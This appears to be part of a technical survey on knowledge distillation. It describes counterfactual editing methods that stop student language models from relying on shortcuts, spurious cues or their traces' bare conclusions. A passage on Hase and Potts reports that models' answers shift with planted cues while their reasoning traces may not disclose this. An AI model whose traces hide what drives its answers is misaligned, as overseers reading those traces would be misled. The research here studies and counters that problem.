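1. Pick a feature that the student may rely on, such as the phrase "how many ways" in a question.
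2. Change only that feature, for example by rewording the phrase.
3. Give the changed text to the teacher and record its response.
4. Train the student to respond in the same way.

The example teaches the student to ignore the edited feature if the teacher's response stays the same, and to follow it if the response changes. Training needs both kinds of example, because a student that sees only edits that don't change the response could learn to ignore edits in general.

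### Editing a passage and asking again

*COFFEQA* (Kehelella and Dutta, 2026) uses a similar procedure for questions about a passage. Suppose the question is when a bridge opened, and the passage gives the year as 1932. A language model picks another answer of the same type, say 1957, and changes the passage as little as possible to support it. The teacher then answers the question again from the new passage.

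A score determines whether the edited example is good enough to use:

$$\text{CFD} = \frac{L(A' \mid Q, C')\,/\,L(A' \mid Q)}{F + \delta}.$$

Q is the question, C′ the edited passage and A′ the new answer. L is the teacher's loss on the new answer, F is the word overlap between the teacher's response and that answer, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the teacher's loss on "1957" is 4.0 without the passage and 0.2 with it, and the teacher answers "1957", the score is about 0.05. A low score means the teacher gave the new answer and the passage made that answer much easier to predict. The student trains on the original and edited examples together, matching both the answers and the teacher's probabilities.

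With 16 to 256 training examples, this raised the average score of a small T5 student on five sets of questions from 66.42 to 69.27, and that of a Qwen2.5 student from 66.21 to 67.72. Kehelella and Dutta also replaced the answers in the test passages with random ones of the same type, and scored the students on whether they gave the replacement. Unlike ordinary accuracy, this measures whether the answer depends on the passage. The T5 student's score on this second test rose from 66.72 to 69.55, and the Qwen2.5 student's from 49.23 to 53.55.

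The comparison favors the method, though. The comparison group trained on the examples where the teacher was least certain, and Kehelella and Dutta had found that such examples make distillation worse. Their method used half as many of these examples. Every edit also changes something the student should follow, so the method could help with the evidence bypass that Xu and colleagues measured, but it doesn't teach a student to ignore anything. It covers short answers rather than traces.

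Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations*, explain mathematically why such edits can be informative. They study classification, where changing "I loved the movie" to "I hated the movie" flips the teacher's label. In a simple model (logistic regression), the information an example gives about the teacher's rule is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the teacher's probability for one of the two labels. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so an example near the point where the label changes gives about 25 times as much information as a clear-cut one. Hamman and colleagues distinguish this from causal inference. Their edits show where the teacher's label changes, but not necessarily why.

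### Traces that lead to a different answer

*SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier method, edits the trace instead of the question. It aims to stop a student from answering straight from the question and ignoring its own trace. The teacher was the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, and the students were 3-billion-parameter T5 models. The questions tested common sense and factual knowledge.

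The teacher first receives a question with its correct answer and writes a trace to support it. To discourage vague traces, the program picks the token t with the highest value of

$$\log P(t \mid a) + \log \frac{P(t \mid a)}{P(t \mid a')},$$

where a is the correct answer and a′ is either a wrong answer or a blank. Both probabilities also depend on the question and the text so far.

One example question asks whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries. Suppose the teacher could begin with "The", as in "The back is a part of the body", or with "Manual", as in "Manual labor can cause back pain". If "The" has a probability of 0.4 whether or not the teacher is given the answer, it scores −0.92. If "Manual" has a probability of 0.3 with the answer and 0.05 without it, it scores 0.59 and is chosen. People who checked 100 traces judged that 63 percent of those written by contrast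 with a wrong answer supported the correct answer, compared with 48 percent of those written in the usual way.

Next, the teacher receives a wrong answer and writes a trace that argues for it. The student then trains on the sum of two losses:

$$L = -\sum_i \log P(t_i \mid q, t_{<i}) \;-\; \sum_{t_i \in a'} \log P(t_i \mid q, r', t_{<i}).$$

The first sum covers the correct trace and answer for question q. In the second, the student receives the misleading trace r′ and has to give the wrong answer it leads to. This sum covers only the answer, so the student doesn't practise writing misleading traces.

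The same question now has two answers in the training data, so a student that uses only the question can't predict both. However, each example starts with the keyword "Factual" or "Counterfactual", and the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question is always the opposite of the right one. A student could therefore fit both kinds of example by answering from the question and reversing the answer whenever the keyword is "Counterfactual". The training doesn't rule out this shortcut, so tests are needed to show whether the student still uses it.

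Wang and colleagues replaced half the tokens in a student's own trace at random and had the student answer from the damaged trace. A student trained on traces written by people lost as little as 1.1 points of accuracy, so its answers hardly depended on its trace. Students trained on the misleading traces lost more accuracy than students trained without them, and gained more when given a trace written to support the correct answer. Their ordinary accuracy was about the same as other distilled students', so the method increased dependence on the trace without improving the answers.

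These tests intervene on the trace, so they support causal claims about the link between trace and answer. They don't show which part of the trace matters. Several of the printed traces end with a conclusion such as "Thus, someone with back pain would not enjoy picking strawberries", and a student that copied this conclusion would pass both tests. The method also reveals little about the teacher's reasons, because the teacher receives each answer in advance and generates an argument for it.

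### Practising on faulty traces

CoPeD, the method in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, also uses wrong traces, but never trains the student to give a wrong answer. ChatGPT wrote a correct and a faulty trace for questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 difficult tasks. In one training task, the student receives the question and writes the correct trace, the words "the rationale is right", and the answer. In the other, it receives the question, the faulty trace, and the words "the rationale is wrong", and writes the correct trace.

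Each question therefore still has only one answer in the data, so a shortcut from question to answer fits as well as before. A student could even do the correction task by ignoring the faulty trace and writing a correct one from the question.

CoPeD also gives more weight to examples in which the trace is supposed to support the answer well. If an example has a loss of Lᵣ on its trace and Lₐ on its answer, its weight is proportional to

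$$\exp\left(-\frac{L_r + L_a + |L_r - L_a|}{\tau}\right) = \exp\left(-\frac{2\max(L_r, L_a)}{\tau}\right),$$

where τ controls how much the weights vary. The version on the right follows because adding two numbers and the gap between them gives twice the larger one. An example with a trace loss of 0.8 and an answer loss of 0.1 therefore gets the same weight as one where both are 0.8. With τ at 5, the value used for the larger students, an example whose larger loss is 1.8 gets about two thirds of that weight. The formula favors examples that the student already predicts well. It can't distinguish a student that gets the answer from the trace from one that gets it from the question, since both can have a low answer loss.

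The table gives accuracy in percent for two students. "Other tests" is the average of four tests on material outside the training tasks.

| Training | LLaMA2-7B, BIG-Bench Hard | LLaMA2-7B, other tests | Mistral-7B, BIG-Bench Hard | Mistral-7B, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 58.5 | 40.7 | 72.5 | 48.9 |
| SCOTT | 43.1 | 28.7 | 31.9 | 38.2 |
| Trace and answer in separate steps | 60.2 | 47.3 | 70.5 | 59.4 |
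| CoPeD | 69.8 | 48.7 | 75.2 | 57.7 |

A shortcut learned from the training tasks should fail most often on unfamiliar tasks, so a student without it should gain most there. Compared with training on the trace and answer in separate steps, CoPeD raised LLaMA2-7B's score by 9.6 points on familiar tasks but only 1.3 on unfamiliar ones, and it slightly lowered Mistral-7B's score on unfamiliar tasks. SCOTT's low scores are hard to interpret because its own experiments used a different teacher, different students and different questions.

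CoPeD measured faithfulness by asking ChatGPT and GPT-4 whether each trace supported the student's answer. The share of traces that did rose from 74.2 percent with ordinary distillation to 81.2 percent with CoPeD. But this agreement doesn't show that the student used the trace. In another experiment, the student could hardly tell its correct traces from its faulty ones. When told which traces had led to wrong answers, it corrected 15 to 30 percent of those answers. The claim that CoPeD improved accuracy by cutting the link between question and answer is therefore a hypothesis.

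### Removing tokens that mislead the student

In *Learning to Focus*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) look for misleading words in the question itself. Their method, LeaF, uses only problems that the teacher solves and the student gets wrong. For every token, it calculates a gradient in each model to measure how strongly a small change to the token would affect that model's loss. It rescales each model's values to run from 0 to 1, subtracts the student's from the teacher's, and rescales the differences. The tokens with the lowest values affect the student much more than the teacher.

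Here is an invented example, with phrases in place of single tokens: "Tom bakes for 3 hours and fills 4 boxes with 6 rolls each. How many rolls are there?" The teacher answers 24, but the student also multiplies by 3 and answers 72.

| Phrase | Teacher | Student | Difference | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom bakes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| for 3 hours | 0.10 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.00 |
| and fills 4 boxes | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
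| with 6 rolls each | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| How many rolls are there? | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.77 |

With a threshold of 0.10, only "for 3 hours" is a candidate for removal. The pruned question is "Tom bakes and fills 4 boxes with 6 rolls each. How many rolls are there?" LeaF keeps it only if both models now answer 24.

The student then trains on both versions. If X is the original question, A the removed phrase and y the response, the loss is

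$$L = \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(y \mid X)\,\|\,p_S(y \mid X)\big) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(y \mid X \setminus A)\,\|\,p_S(y \mid X \setminus A)\big),$$

where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities and λ sets the balance between the terms. Suppose the response is a single number, and the teacher gives 24 a probability of 98 percent and 72 the other 2 percent, for both versions. If the student gives 24 a probability of 20 percent on the original question and 90 percent on the pruned one, the two terms are about 1.48 and 0.05. Most of the pressure to ignore the 3 hours comes from the original question, which ordinary distillation also uses. The pruned copy mainly shows the student that the remaining words are enough.

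LeaF can also remove misleading tokens from a trace. It treats the first part of a response as input, removes them from that part, and trains the student on the rest of the response. The table gives average scores on three mathematics tests.

| Student | Before training | Ordinary distillation | LeaF, questions only | LeaF, questions and responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 25.0 | 33.0 | 34.4 | 34.7 |
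| LLaMA3.2-3B | 44.3 | 50.3 | 51.9 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 42.9 | 60.4 | 62.0 | 62.5 |

On programming tests, the full method beat ordinary distillation by 2.1 to 2.6 points. Removing the same number of tokens at random did worse than ordinary distillation on two of the three mathematics tests, so the benefit doesn't come simply from training on altered copies. But random removal can delete a number the problem needs, so a fairer control would remove random phrases whose absence doesn't change the teacher's answer.

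Of the three methods, causal language is best justified for LeaF, because it selects phrases whose removal leaves the teacher's answer correct but changes the student's from wrong to right, the pattern that defines causal confusion. Some phrases will pass this test by chance, since almost any rewording can change a small model's answer to a problem it has just failed. Guo and colleagues found that removing the suspect tokens raised students' accuracy on mathematics problems by more than 20 percent before any training. Randomly deleting tokens from the same problems would show how much of that gain was due to chance.

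After training, however, they measured only accuracy on ordinary tests and compared attention maps for one problem. They would need to repeat the removal test on new questions to find out whether the student had stopped relying on misleading phrases. They also call these tokens confounders, but both models can see them, so "nuisance features" is a better description. Spencer and colleagues made the same objection to de Haan and colleagues.

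### "Causal" as a description of the text

*Causal Distillation* (Muhebwa and Osman, 2025) uses the word "causal" more loosely. GPT-4 wrote explanations of why evidence supports or contradicts climate claims, and three small models learned to reproduce such explanations through ordinary supervised training. The method is causal in the sense that the explanations discuss causes and effects, but Muhebwa and Osman did not alter the evidence or an explanation to see what changed.

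The researchers scored each student by matching every sentence in its explanation with the most similar sentence in GPT-4's, and vice versa, then averaging the similarities. The scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.91, but without the students' scores from before training, we can't tell how much they learned. A high score also doesn't guarantee correct causal reasoning. Muhebwa and Osman report that students sometimes reversed cause and effect, for example by suggesting that rising temperatures increase carbon dioxide emissions. They acknowledge that a student can also copy the teacher's errors.

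### Why text is hard to mask

The search over masks that de Haan and colleagues used for control tasks is hard to apply to text. A question of 100 tokens has about 10³⁰ possible masks. Estimating a separate contribution for each token would work badly because a word's effect depends on the other words, as the effect of "not" depends on what follows it.

Removing words can also break a sentence, whereas setting one of a robot's inputs to zero still leaves a valid list of numbers. When Guo and colleagues removed all the suspect phrases from a question at once, the 3-billion-parameter student scored 49.2 percent on MATH-500, below the 50.0 percent from ordinary distillation. When they removed one phrase at a time instead, it scored 54.4 percent.

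A mask for a robot also applies to the whole task, but the same words can be irrelevant to one question and essential to another. "For 3 hours" matters if the question asks for rolls per hour, but not if it asks for the number of rolls. Other potentially misleading features, such as a trace's length or layout, don't belong to any particular token. COFFEQA avoids much of this difficulty by editing only answers that are people, places, organisations, dates or numbers and excluding all other questions.

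Images may be easier to edit in this way. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses a model that separates an image's features so that a program can change them independently. A teacher then judges whether an edit changed the feature that should determine the label. If the edit changed only irrelevant features, the edited image goes back into the training data with its original label, which teaches the student to ignore that change. A text version would need an editor that could, for example, remove every sign of confidence from a trace without altering the mathematics.

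### Teachers that take the same shortcut

Querying the teacher on an edited prompt helps only if the teacher responds well to the edit. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) added cues to two-option exam questions, such as a remark that a professor favored one option. One set of six cues changed gpt-oss-120b's answers 35 percent of the time on average, and another set changed them 16 percent of the time. If this model were the teacher, a student trained to match its responses would learn to follow the cues too.

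The methods above only partly handle this problem. COFFEQA rejects edited passages that the teacher doesn't follow, so the student doesn't copy those failures. LeaF skips every problem that the teacher gets wrong, including those where the same phrase misleads both models. It also skips problems where both models take the same shortcut and happen to be right. Finding those cases requires an independent source of correct answers, such as a program that checks the mathematics.

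Hase and Potts train the model to disclose its reliance on cues, without trying to reduce that reliance. They reward a trace if a second model can use it to predict what the first would answer without the cue. This improved the detection of cue-driven answers by about 35 points, on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The improvement didn't carry over to cues that pointed away from an option instead of towards one.

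### Choosing questions by disagreement

De Haan and colleagues also choose their queries, by finding states where the candidate policies disagree. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) does something similar with classifiers, including one for text. In its example, the training pictures show cows only on grass and camels only on sand, so a classifier can fit them perfectly by recognising either the animal or the background. Labelling one picture of a cow in the desert shows which rule is right.

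Their network has several outputs, called heads, each trained to predict the training labels. The network also receives unlabelled examples in which the features no longer always go together. Training makes the heads' predictions on these examples as statistically independent as possible, which pushes the heads to use different features. The program then finds the examples where the heads disagree most, obtains their labels, and keeps the head that gets the most right. With two heads, 16 labels were enough.

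Making the heads different was essential. In a bird classification task where the background always matched the type of bird during training, this method reached 82.4 percent accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background. When Lee and colleagues instead trained two networks separately in the usual way and chose between them with the same kind of query, accuracy was only 36.0 percent. Both networks had probably learned the background, so choosing between them helped little.

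The text task was MultiNLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Lee and colleagues altered the training data so that an irrelevant feature predicted the label perfectly. Each MultiNLI example needs only one label, whereas two students writing traces will constantly differ in wording. To apply the method to traces, a developer would first have to ignore differences such as "So" and "Thus", and look for prefixes after which the students reach different results. For example, a student that redoes the calculation and one that always writes "Yes, that's right" would disagree after "17 × 23 = 381. Wait, let me check", so the developer should ask the teacher to continue from there.
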